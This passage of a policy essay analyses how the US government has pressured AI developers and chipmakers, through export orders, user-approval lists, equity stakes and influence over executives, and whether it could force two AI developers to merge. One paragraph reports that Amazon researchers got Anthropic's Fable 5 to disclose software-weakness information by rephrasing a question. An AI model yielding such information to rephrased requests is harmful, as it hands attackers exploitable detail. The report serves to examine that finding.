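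| Intel, 2025 | Grants awarded but not yet paid | About 10% of the company | 9.9%, with a conditional right to buy more | 15 days |
| Chip exports to China, 2026 | The same kind of licence, for better chips | 25% of the sales | A 25% tariff on chips that pass through the United States | About five weeks |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Foreign nationals' access to two models | An end to that access | Withdrawal of both models for every customer | One day |
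| Anthropic and OpenAI, July 2026 | The power to restrict models again | Approval of who may use new models | Approval, which the White House calls voluntary | About five weeks after the June order |
| Nvidia, November 2026 | Export licences | The return of its chief executive | His return | Six days after the board ruled it out |
| AI developers, since 2025 | No grants that they could convert into shares | Shares given voluntarily | Nothing by early December 2026 | Almost two years of talks |

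### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline for everyone the same day, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*.

It closed the models to Americans too because Anthropic had no quick way to tell them apart from everyone else. A developer usually knows a customer by an email address and a payment card, neither of which proves citizenship. Businesses also build Claude into their own products, so a hospital in Ohio might pass the model's answers to a Canadian nurse without Anthropic's knowledge. Some of the engineers who help run the models and watch for misuse are also foreign. Wilful violations of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, so Anthropic could hardly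 risk guessing who was allowed access.

With more time, the developer could probably have checked identities and reopened the models to verified Americans. In a long ban, it would then have lost all its foreign customers but only some of its American ones.

According to press reports that Roytburg cites, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to reveal information about software weaknesses by rephrasing a question, and Amazon took the finding to the White House. Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and said rival models could find them without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability a normal feature of any model that writes secure code. Chris Wysopal, who signed it, complained that there was "nothing open and public" about how officials judged the danger.

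Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. On the Monday, its leaders met the Commerce undersecretary, the national cyber director and the head of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, Semafor reported. The department lifted the order by the end of the month. It is unclear what, if anything, Anthropic promised in return.

The 18-day interruption cost Anthropic little relative to its size. Even at its third-quarter rate, losing all revenue for those days would have cost about $3.3 billion, and the actual loss was much smaller because older Claude models stayed available. An indefinite ban would have been much more harmful, because customers would have moved to rivals whose newest models still worked.

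The order also makes American developers look more exposed. Licence requirements for chip exports threaten little of their business, because they do most of their computing in the United States, but those for models can stop their sales at home as well as abroad, at least for a time.

The legal basis was doubtful, because in 2009 the department advised that a company that only lets foreigners use its computers is not exporting anything. But Anthropic needed its models back before a judge was likely to rule.

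### Who may use new models

In July, officials gained a standing role in model releases. CNBC reported on 17 July, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, explains that the companies had previously chosen users themselves, Anthropic through Project Glasswing for its Mythos model and OpenAI through a similar initiative called Daybreak. The government now had to approve both lists of users under a programme called Gold Eagle.

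Officials' main concern was hacking. A model that can help a bank find flaws in its software can also help a thief find them, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already called in bank chief executives to discuss the risks from Mythos, according to Semafor. A recent executive order had set up a voluntary review of future models.

The White House says that taking part in Gold Eagle is also voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagree. Both may be partly right, because no one has shown that either company had to submit its list, but Anthropic had just seen what the Commerce Department could do in a day.

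Approval gives officials a less visible way to apply pressure than a ban. Leading developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited two months for approval of its list could lose most of its lead if officials approved a rival's list promptly. The delayed company could start considering a merger even if officials never mentioned one. No evidence has emerged that officials have used the lists this way.

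### A share of chip sales to China

In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring an export licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had weakened so it could sell it in China. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold there, and the department issued licences. Trump said he had first asked for 20%.

The government collected little, if anything. That month, Nvidia told investors that officials had published no rule for collecting the money, and Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and export control law forbids fees for considering a licence application, so a rule would have exposed the government to a lawsuit.

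Officials found a way round this for the H200, a better chip. Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales to China in return for a 25% share. The January 2026 licensing rule required exporters to have the chips tested in the United States first, so they had to import them, and the government charged a 25% tariff on those imports. Mint puts the government's share at an estimated 15% to 20%, which doesn't match the tariff rate.

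Nvidia had good reason to accept. If it sold $10 billion of H20 chips, 15% would cost it $1.5 billion, whereas without a licence it would lose all the sales. The payment would go to the same government that had imposed the restriction.

The payment had nothing to do with security, because paying the Treasury doesn't make a chip safer to sell to China. Officials still made it a condition of a licence, and neither company sued. Officials would find it harder to require a merger this way, but the lack of connection to the law's purpose would not necessarily stop them.

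### The Intel stake

On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign because of his past business ties to China. Tan met him at the White House on 11 August. On 22 August Intel signed an agreement (Intel, 2025) to sell the Commerce Department 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion that Washington had already awarded in grants (Chowdhry, 2025, *Intel*).

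*USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) describes board papers that emerged in a shareholder's lawsuit. According to the papers, a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". They also record advice that "rejection will have consequences" and that the board should consider the benefits of "having a friend in this administration", including help with customers.

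This is the clearest evidence of a threat in any of these cases, though it is second-hand. The papers summarise what others told the finance chief, and directors who expected criticism had a reason to record that they had little choice. The full meeting notes remain sealed.

Paisner (2026), the shareholder who sued, argues in *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* that Intel got nothing meaningful for the shares and that no law lets the government acquire them. Intel had received $2.2 billion in grants by June 2025 and had earned another $850 million that the government had not yet paid. Its finance chief had called the grant agreement "ironclad" in December 2024. These are one side's arguments, and the case was still at an early stage when the Commerce Department moved it to federal court in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal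 Court* (2026).

Intel was also in a weak position. It had lost $16.6 billion in a single quarter of 2024, and Fortune (2025) noted that it had missed the move to mobile phones and fallen further behind in AI. A company with large cash reserves and no grants to lose could have waited for the courts to rule.

The deal has since paid off for both sides. By April 2026 the government's stake was worth $36 billion, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*, and Trump often cites the gain. That makes similar deals attractive.

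### Stakes in 41 companies, and perhaps Nvidia

The US government had stakes in 41 companies by the Cato Institute's count, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Cato, a free-market think tank, objects to most of the stakes. The companies include Trilogy Metals, an exploration company that gave the Defense Department 10% in return for $35.6 million, and Lithium Americas, which gave the Energy Department the right to buy 5% in return for deferred loan payments. Deutscher (2026) reported in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* that in May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give $2.013 billion in grants to IBM, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries and seven other companies working on quantum computers, in exchange for shares.

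Most of these companies wanted federal money. By February 2026 the government had committed only about $10 billion to its stakes, most of it to Intel. By contrast, a 5% stake in Anthropic alone would have been worth $75 billion at its listing value. Tad DeHaven of Cato told CBS News that the administration had built the portfolio without legislation, whereas Congress approved the 2008 bank rescues.

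Trump has also talked about the government taking a stake in Nvidia. "It's probably not too late," he told the New York Post in late November. Semafor quoted White House officials on 1 December saying that people should take the idea seriously, although Trump hadn't raised it with the company. The same percentage stake as the government holds in Intel would be worth almost $400 billion.

Days after the Intel deal in August 2025, Bessent told Fox Business that Nvidia didn't need "financial support", according to Quartz's *Scott Bessent rules out a U.S. stake in Nvidia after Intel deal*. Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) presents this argument as a response to the latest proposal, but he made it in 2025 and it may no longer be his view. The argument still holds, and it applies equally to AI developers that can raise tens of billions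 of dollars from private investors.

Trump himself worries that someone might accuse the government of insider trading. He also personally owns tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia shares. Another obstacle is that Nvidia, unlike Intel, has received no large federal grants that officials could convert into shares. Primack thinks Trump's leverage comes instead from his influence over Nvidia's chief executive.

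### The return of Nvidia's chief executive

According to TRT Haber's *ABD Hazine Bakanı*, Nvidia's board announced an independent inquiry on 8 November after reports of Jensen Huang's affair. Huang left his posts within days, and Colette Kress, the finance chief, temporarily took over. The board ruled out his return but reinstated him six days later, on 23 November. Trump said on CNBC that he had "felt very strongly about it".

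The president and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent disagreed. On 15 November Bessent said on Fox News that Nvidia should quickly find a successor to Jensen Huang from outside the company, according to HuffPost Greece's *Διάδοχο του Τζένσεν Χουάνγκ εκτός εταιρείας και μάλιστα γρήγορα*. He also said that if Nvidia were a bank, "a lot of the executives would be removed" (Ma, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says if Nvidia was a bank*). The board ignored Bessent and did what the president wanted.

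That is fairly good evidence of presidential influence, but weak evidence of coercion. CBS News calls the White House's role "instrumental", and Primack writes that Trump has shown he can "bully" the board. Nobody has published a threat like the one in Intel's papers. The board also had a commercial reason to change its mind, because Nvidia's market value fell when Huang left and partly recovered after he came back. Pressure from a president and a falling share price are together enough to move directors without a threat. A merger would be harder to get this way unless the shareholders wanted it too.

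By contrast, Trump wanted Tan to leave Intel, and Tan kept his job after the company agreed to hand over shares. According to Paisner's complaint, Trump himself linked the two. An executive who owes his job to the president may find the next request hard to refuse, and so might directors who owe their seats to that executive. Primack expects any new Nvidia directors to be loyal to Huang and therefore to Trump.

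This method would work better on some AI developers than on others. Alphabet's directors could replace the head of Google DeepMind, and the OpenAI Foundation's directors could replace OpenAI's whole board, so both groups could receive calls like the ones Nvidia's directors received. At Meta and SpaceX, Zuckerberg and Musk have enough votes to keep their jobs even if the president wants them removed.

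### Proposals to take shares in AI developers

The idea of a public stake in AI developers came from OpenAI's Sam Altman, who pitched it to Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. The companies would give the shares voluntarily, and the government might pay the returns to American households. At OpenAI's latest valuation, the 5% stake he reportedly suggested in July would be worth $62.5 billion.

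Altman's motives are open to interpretation. A public stake might soften the hostility to AI that threatens the data centres OpenAI needs, and NOTUS says it could make a federal bailout more likely. If every leading developer gave 5%, OpenAI would lose nothing relative to its rivals.

In June Trump said that "pieces could be given to the American public" and promised to meet the heads of the big companies. By the autumn he was more tentative. His advisers disagreed about what to do with any shares. Bessent wanted them to fund Trump Accounts, the government's savings accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund.

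Semafor reported that executives at Microsoft and Meta rejected the idea, and a person familiar with the matter told NOTUS that Anthropic was not discussing it with the government. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute pointed out that AI companies are unlikely to pay normal dividends for a long time, so households might wait years for any payment.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill that would require leading AI companies to pay a one-time tax of 50% in stock into a public fund, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon also wants the government to take 50%. Trump said that he and Sanders were not "that far apart" on the economics, but only Congress can impose such a tax, whereas a company can refuse a request for 5%.

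Semafor's reporter suggested that the June controls on Anthropic could prove "a stepping stone" to public ownership, but they had not led to it by early December. Nobody has shown that officials asked for shares in return for lifting the controls, though the Intel papers show that such a request could stay private for more than a year.

### Export consortia and "national champions"

In November the administration rewarded groups of companies for working together. It had called for proposals in April under the American AI Exports Program, which helps companies sell complete packages of American chips, models, security and applications abroad. Industry groups submitted 78 applications by the end of June. On 16 November the Commerce Department chose 33 consortia led by 19 companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM,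 Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*.

Members receive help selling to foreign governments, priority in export licence processing and access to federal financing. Selection does not come with a contract. A second route opened on 30 November for groups that form around a particular foreign deal.

The "national champions" label came from a Wall Street Journal report that officials would soon give that title to more than two dozen companies, including Nvidia, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, as relayed by Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI*. The benefits described there match those of the export programme, so the champions list and the programme are probably the same. However, ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, published the day after the announcement, treats the list as a separate plan that was still to come.

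A national champion is usually one company that a state favours over its domestic rivals, whereas this programme spreads its benefits over many. Its selection criteria, as summarised by Mondaq, cover national security, cybersecurity and policy goals, and none requires consortium members to combine their ownership. A consortium also joins companies that make different things, so it is more likely to link a developer with a chip designer than with another developer.

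But the commerce secretary makes the final choice. A future secretary could favour a group that included two developers with a joint model, and offer it faster export licences than either could get alone. Faster licences would be worth little to a company that sells mostly at home.

The closest thing to pooled computing power is the Genesis Mission Consortium, a federal research hub. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that in October companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and AMD contributed AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion. That is less than half of what Anthropic alone spent on computing in the second quarter. The hub works on shared research problems, and each company keeps control of its own training runs.

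### Why officials have not asked for a merger

Governments can win smaller demands much more easily, as the model of the owners' decision predicts. Alder's owners would accept a merger to avoid a $400 billion loss only if they thought the government was more than 37.5% likely to carry out its threat. They should give up 5% of the company, worth $50 billion, once they think that likelihood is above 12.5%. Officials can make another demand later.

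Each successful government request also needed only one company to agree, whereas a merger needs two. Intel's board approved its deal, and Anthropic could withdraw its models without anyone else's approval.

The administration seemed to want money from chip exports, control over dangerous models, influence at strategic companies and more sales abroad. It got most of this without a merger, and merging OpenAI with Anthropic would have provided little of it.

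The absence of any public demand for a merger is weaker evidence than it looks that no government has sought one. Intel's directors learned in August 2025 that refusing the government would have consequences, but the public learned this only after a shareholder sued. A private company such as OpenAI has no public shareholders who could sue. An official may have suggested a merger to a developer and dropped the idea when the company refused, without the public finding out.

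### Whether a part-owner could vote for a merger or broker one

A government that held shares in AI developers could vote for a merger, but its votes would usually not decide the outcome. Under the Intel agreement, the government must vote as Intel's board recommends, with exceptions to protect its own interests. On those terms, its shares would help pass a merger that Alder's directors already wanted, but would be almost no use if they opposed it.

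Without such a restriction, 5% would still be too little, and even Sanders's 50% might not be enough. At Anthropic, where one special share carries 50.1% of the votes, a government that owned half of the ordinary shares would have about a quarter of the votes, if all those shares could vote. At Meta, Zuckerberg could outvote a government that owned every ordinary share. To gain control, the government would need Congress to give its shares extra votes or cancel the founders'.

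A golden share like the one at U.S. Steel gives the government a veto, so it can block a merger but can't start one. A warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, could be more useful. Intel gave the government a warrant for up to 5% more of the company at $20 a share, which the government can use only if Intel's share of its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%. That warrant penalises Intel for giving up control of its factories, and officials could ask Alder for one that penalised it for staying independent. But even if the government could buy 5% of Alder for almost nothing, Alder's owners would lose only about $50 billion, a third of what the merger would cost them.

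A government that owned part of both Alder and Birch could more plausibly broker a merger than bring one about by voting its shares. It could propose terms, promise not to bring an antitrust case and offer export permissions to the combined company. If the merger added $200 billion to their joint value, a 5% holder would gain $10 billion. In the U.S. Steel deal, two companies that wanted to combine gave the government a lasting veto to get its approval. That precedent shows how officials could benefit from a merger that the companies themselves proposed, but it is weak evidence on whether they could impose one.

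Owning shares would also make the government's threats less believable, because it would lose money by carrying them out. In the earlier example, Alder's owners put the chance of losing their chips at 0.5, because the government would gain $100 billion by following through and might lose anything from zero to $200 billion. If the government owned 5% of Alder, following through would also cost it $20 billion in share value, and the chance would fall to 0.4, only just enough to make the owners accept a merger. With 10%, it would fall to 0.3 and the owners would refuse. This assumes that officials care about the value of the public's shares, as a president who boasts about Intel's rising stock price probably does.

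## Private capital, political influence and staff mobility as sources of resistance

Intel gave the government almost a tenth of its shares in 2025, when it was losing customers and needed grants the government was holding. The leading AI developers are better placed to refuse such a demand. They can raise very large sums from private investors, they spend money on politics, and rivals are eager to hire their staff. But each of these protections could fail, and officials could use some of them against the companies.

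### Cash and computing bills

Anthropic completed its share sale in November 2026 at $83 a share, above the range it had expected (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). Existing shareholders sold a small part of the 980 million shares, so about $79.4 billion of the $81.3 billion raised went to the company (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The private sale to chip and cloud companies brought in another $26 billion. Together with the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held at the end of September, this comes to roughly $237 billion, before any spending since then.

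| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's valuation | OpenAI's valuation |
|---|---|---|
| February | $380 billion | |
| March | | $852 billion |
| May | $965 billion | |
| November | About $1.5 trillion at the offer price | $1.25 trillion |

The May figure for Anthropic came from a $65 billion funding round led by the investment firms Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. That was less than three months after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. Anthropic's valuation almost quadrupled in nine months, whereas in jhallard's thought experiment government pressure frightened investors away. The company's very fast growth probably outweighed the political risk for investors, who might be less forgiving of a slow-growing developer.

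Anthropic's computing commitments are much larger than its cash. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the October filing, put them at roughly $800 billion. The amendment of 2 November gave about $895.4 billion for all purchases and leases, according to The Tech Portal. That is almost four times the $237 billion, and the total rose slightly in the amendment of 10 November. But Anthropic has until 2045 to pay, and only $69.8 billion of the 2 November total falls due within 12 months.

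Mowshowitz also calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, and that it had taken in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. The company reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, according to The Tech Portal.

If government hostility drove away half of Anthropic's revenue overnight, the company would fall short by about $36 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, including its existing operating loss. If its costs stayed the same, $237 billion would cover that gap for more than six years. If the $37 billion a year it expects to pay SpaceX were entirely additional to those costs, the money would last about three years.

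Three years is long enough for most lawsuits. Judge Lin blocked most of the penalties against Anthropic within a month and ruled on the main claims within six. But cash can't replace permission that only the government can grant. If the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models for a year, the company could still pay its staff and suppliers while its customers moved to rivals.

Cash also makes a government rescue less attractive. In the earlier example, a $40 billion offer mattered to Alder only after its value had fallen by 70%. Anthropic could reach that position if its customers spent less while its bills stayed the same. It warned investors that slower growth could strain its finances and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

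OpenAI is harder to judge because it doesn't publish its cash balance. It reportedly expects to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, far more than it has raised, so it will have to keep raising money from investors. This autumn it cut its fundraising target when AI stocks fell. An official who wanted to hurt OpenAI could therefore do the most damage just before a funding round.

Some investors also need government approvals. The buyers in Anthropic's private share sale were AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Nvidia and AMD need export licences, and TSMC needs American permission to ship some of its chips. These companies can't take back money they have already paid, but officials could discourage them from investing again.

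A large stake does not guarantee loyalty either. Amazon reportedly told the White House about a weakness it had found in Fable 5, although it had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more. Anthropic had also contributed more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon may have found the weakness alarming, but whatever its motive, one of Anthropic's biggest investors set off the government action that took Anthropic's newest models offline.

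### Whether public shareholders help

According to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026), Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its offering for individual investors. That would be about $16 billion of stock at the offer price. The company could also join the Nasdaq-100, an index that many retirement savers hold through funds, after 15 trading days. A government that badly damaged Anthropic would then hurt voters' savings, which makes a severe threat less credible.

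A stock market listing also makes it harder to pressure a company in secret. A public company must report important events, and shareholders can sue its directors. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a company may not mislead investors by denying merger talks that they would consider important. But a company may refuse to comment, so it could keep an official's threat quiet for some time, as Intel did.

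But officials looking for a way to put pressure on Anthropic can now find much of what they need in the disclosures. Before the S-1, few outsiders could have known that SpaceX can end its computing agreement with Anthropic on 90 days' notice, or which supplier contracts would be hardest to break.

Officials can also move the share price, though the effect is hard to separate from ordinary trading. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the shares rose as high as $114.99 on their first day and were around $95 by mid-afternoon. They fell 17% within hours without any new government action, so a hostile remark would have to cause a much larger fall to stand out.

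A lower share price doesn't take away the cash Anthropic has already raised, but new shares would be a more expensive way to raise money and employees' stock would be worth less. Ordinary shareholders would be upset, but they can't replace the board because the founders and the trust control the important votes. Nvidia's directors had no such protection when its share price fell and the president wanted Jensen Huang back.

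Amodei said on the day of the listing that Anthropic "will not bend to either business or political pressure" and that the money strengthened its resolve. Any chief executive might promise new shareholders not to bend, but the claim about the money is plausible for as long as the company keeps it in reserve.

OpenAI has no public shareholders, so its investors would probably hear privately, if at all, about a government demand to merge. They are also fewer and easier to consult than a public company's shareholders, which could help OpenAI organise resistance quickly. But if officials won over Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, few other investors would have the resources to replace them.

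### Lobbying, election money and former officials

The leading developers spend little on federal lobbying for their size. According to mandatory filings with Congress, OpenAI spent $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic's spending rose from $720,000 to just over $3 million, less than 0.1% of its revenue. Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, on issues well beyond AI.

Fierce Government Relations' *Lobbying Registration* (2025) gives more detail on what Anthropic wanted. The Washington firm began representing Anthropic on 1 November 2025. It listed subjects including AI safety, national security, export controls and permits for energy projects, which cover most of the dependencies that officials could use against a developer. All six registered lobbyists had worked for Congress or the executive branch, and one had been a special assistant to Trump during his first term.

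Developers also appoint former officials as executives and board members. Paul Nakasone, who had led the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. In January 2026 Meta named Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, as its president. Chris Liddell, a White House deputy chief of staff in the same term, joined Anthropic's board on 13 February 2026.

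Two weeks later, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic's lobbyists and its new director could not prevent that, although the company might have fared worse without them. Access to senior officials may have helped more in June, when the company's leaders met with them within days of the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such influence helps settle disputes but probably can't stop a president from starting them.

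Much larger sums go to elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise unlimited money), said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife. The committee wants a single national approach to AI rules and opposes candidates who favour strict state laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safety rules. By then, Meta had committed about $65 million to its own committees for state elections.

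Much of this money therefore pays for a fight among the developers themselves. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a state AI safety law, while a committee linked to Public First supported him. A merger could divide the industry in the same way. If officials planned to put Birch's chief executive in charge of the merged company, Birch would have good reason to lobby for the merger. In the earlier example, the government had an even chance of persuading each company, and so a one in four chance of persuading both. With Birch already in favour, the chance of winning over both would rise to one in two.

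Developers outside the merger would lobby too. Meta or SpaceXAI might oppose a plan that gave two rivals most of the country's chips, or demand a place in it. Other developers might also welcome a merger if it distracted the merging companies for a year and drove unhappy customers to competitors.

The companies can work together when they face the same cost. In September TechNet, a trade association whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Meta, urged the government to withdraw a proposed fee on visas for skilled workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*). A threat to merge all five developers might unite them in the same way, but a threat to merge only two probably wouldn't.

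Political spending can also make a company a target. Anthropic says in its S-1 that its public positions have drawn criticism from influential politicians and that it could face rules or enforcement that similar rivals don't (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The company still expects to keep supporting political groups. It also mentions a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the risk that the Commerce Department will restore export controls on its models.

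Elon Musk is the clearest example of a donor whose political influence did not last. He spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024, but Trump threatened his government contracts in June 2025. The government's need for SpaceX's rockets protected him more than his donations did.

### Staff as a threat to leave

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of its about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned. Altman returned within a week, and most of the board left.

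During that crisis, OpenAI's directors discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Ilya Sutskever, then an OpenAI director, described the talks in 2025 testimony for a lawsuit. He opposed the merger, other directors were more open to it, and the talks ended after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. No two of today's leading developers are known to have come closer to merging. Even if Anthropic had agreed, the directors would have struggled to complete the merger while nearly all of OpenAI's staff were threatening to leave.

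The staff's threat to leave worked because Microsoft was ready to hire them all. Their departure might also have consolidated the industry, by moving OpenAI's researchers into a much larger company without a merger vote. Employees had money at stake too, since OpenAI was arranging a sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. A merger at a good price would protect that wealth, so it might anger them less than Altman's dismissal did.

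Staff now routinely move between developers. A few researchers Meta hired from rivals in 2025 returned to OpenAI within weeks. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which raised about $2 billion. Two of her co-founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Half of xAI's 12 founders had left by February 2026, when SpaceX bought the company. Some left long before then, so the merger can't explain all the departures.

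Former employees can also build a serious competitor. Seven people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, and investors now value it above OpenAI. But this took them five years and more than $100 billion, so people who quit a merged developer couldn't quickly recreate the competition the merger removed.

In 2025, the venture capital firm SignalFire published some of the best available retention data, based on public career records. It found that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Anthropic had high retention well before its share price rose sharply, which suggests that many of its staff want to work there in particular. These employees might be the hardest to keep after a merger chosen by someone else.

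### Why knowledge held by people limits a merger

A buyer that acquires a developer's model weights, code and data centres doesn't automatically get the tacit knowledge of the people who made them. Because a researcher at the very top might earn 50 times as much as a merely good one, according to jhallard, losing a few people can matter more than the number of departures.

Weapons designers have faced a similar problem. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed designers at American nuclear laboratories and argued in 1995 that designing the weapons took more than written designs and data. Designers learned much of the skill by working together, and a country could partly lose it if nobody kept practising. AI developers can run many more experiments than bomb designers could, so a merged company might relearn what it had lost more quickly, but it would still lose time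 in an industry where rivals are only months apart.

Mergers cause staff to leave even when the owners agree to the deal. In *Predictable Exodus* (2018), the management scholar J. Daniel Kim found that about 33% of workers who joined a larger company through its purchase of their start-up left within a year, compared with 12% of ordinary new hires. The acquired workers had not chosen their new employer, and staff in a forced merger would not have either.

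Suppose that half of Alder's $1,000 billion value depends on what its employees know, and that the company loses this value in proportion to the share who leave. Kim's figures imply that a merger would drive out an extra 21% of the staff. Alder would then lose 0.21 × $500 billion, or $105 billion, which is more than two-thirds of the $150 billion that a merger cost its owners in the earlier examples. The departures would also leave the government with a weaker developer than it had expected.

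Staff departures do less damage if officials mainly want existing models or chips. A trained model keeps working after the people who built it resign, and data centres need relatively few people to run them. Staff have more influence over a merger meant to produce the next generation of models, at least while people still do most of the research.

### Visas, contracts and shares that keep people in place

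Officials could use immigration rules against a developer that refused a merger. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its political positions could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". Between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years, the government approved 219 people to work at Anthropic on H-1B visas, which allow American companies to hire skilled foreigners. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas* notes that this figure is not a count of current staff and that Anthropic's filing does not show the government has taken action against anyone.

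New visa fees would barely affect Anthropic. In 2025 the administration introduced a $100,000 payment for certain new H-1B petitions, which court orders are blocking, and it has proposed another fee of $103,265. Paying both for 219 workers would cost Anthropic about $45 million, or roughly six hours of its revenue. Refusing the visas would do more harm. Rahman reported that the administration has already suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other companies from a programme that many workers need to get a green card, so it does act against particular companies.

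Visa rules can also make a merger easier to carry out. An H-1B worker who leaves a job usually has up to 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country. The administration has proposed ending that grace period. If it does, a foreign researcher who disliked a merger would find it hard to resign before lining up another job. Many of these workers would probably stay with the merged company, at least for a while.

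A government that threatened visas would also risk sending researchers abroad. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and developers in Paris and Toronto would gladly hire people who could no longer work in California. An administration worried about competition from China would find the loss of those researchers hard to defend.

Clearances also reduce the value of a merger. Few foreigners can get them, so a secret national project would lose access to many researchers even if all of them agreed to the merger.

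Employment contracts give companies less power in California than elsewhere. State law voids most noncompete agreements, so a researcher can leave one San Francisco developer and join another the next week. According to press reports in 2025, DeepMind has used such agreements in Britain, in some cases keeping people on full pay for up to a year. This difference could complicate a merger, because some DeepMind staff in Britain would need Google's permission to join a rival, while their American colleagues would not.

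Secrecy rules everywhere let researchers use their general skill in a new job but bar them from taking confidential code or results. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking its secrets as he prepared to join OpenAI. A merger would remove this barrier between Alder and Birch, so their researchers could legally compare unpublished results. This may be the largest research benefit of combining two developers. People who left the merged company would still have to keep its secrets, so a new rival would start without its confidential code and results.

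Employees usually receive shares over several years and lose any unvested ones when they resign. The merged company could convert unvested shares into its own and offer bonuses to people who stay. Anthropic's listing has made it easier for staff to leave, because they can sell vested shares and live on the proceeds. But it has also strengthened the incentive to stay, because a rising share price increases the value of the unvested shares they would lose.

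Anthropic's employees, apart from the founders, could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest, and founders up to a year, according to The Tech Portal. Many employees will therefore be able to sell much more of their stock from about mid-May 2027, which may make them freer to resign unless the share price has fallen badly by then. jhallard argues that many leading researchers are already rich enough to choose their work for its purpose or interest, so bonuses would have the least effect on the people a merged developer most needed to keep.

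### AI systems doing more of the research

Anthropic says in its S-1 that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, Nolan reports. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its models can improve their successors. Anthropic had a commercial reason to stress this, since it was selling shares. But it also warned that this could produce new models faster than people can test them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

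This matters for a merger because an AI system can't quit, and its work leaves code, instructions and records that a new owner can read, whereas a researcher who quits takes their judgement with them. If only a tenth of Alder's value depended on its staff's knowledge, the same departures would cost its owners $21 billion instead of $105 billion, and the total cost of the merger would fall from $150 billion to $66 billion. The chips Alder's owners stand to lose are worth $400 billion to them, so they would then accept a merger if they thought the government was more than 16.5% likely to carry out its threat, rather than 37.5%.

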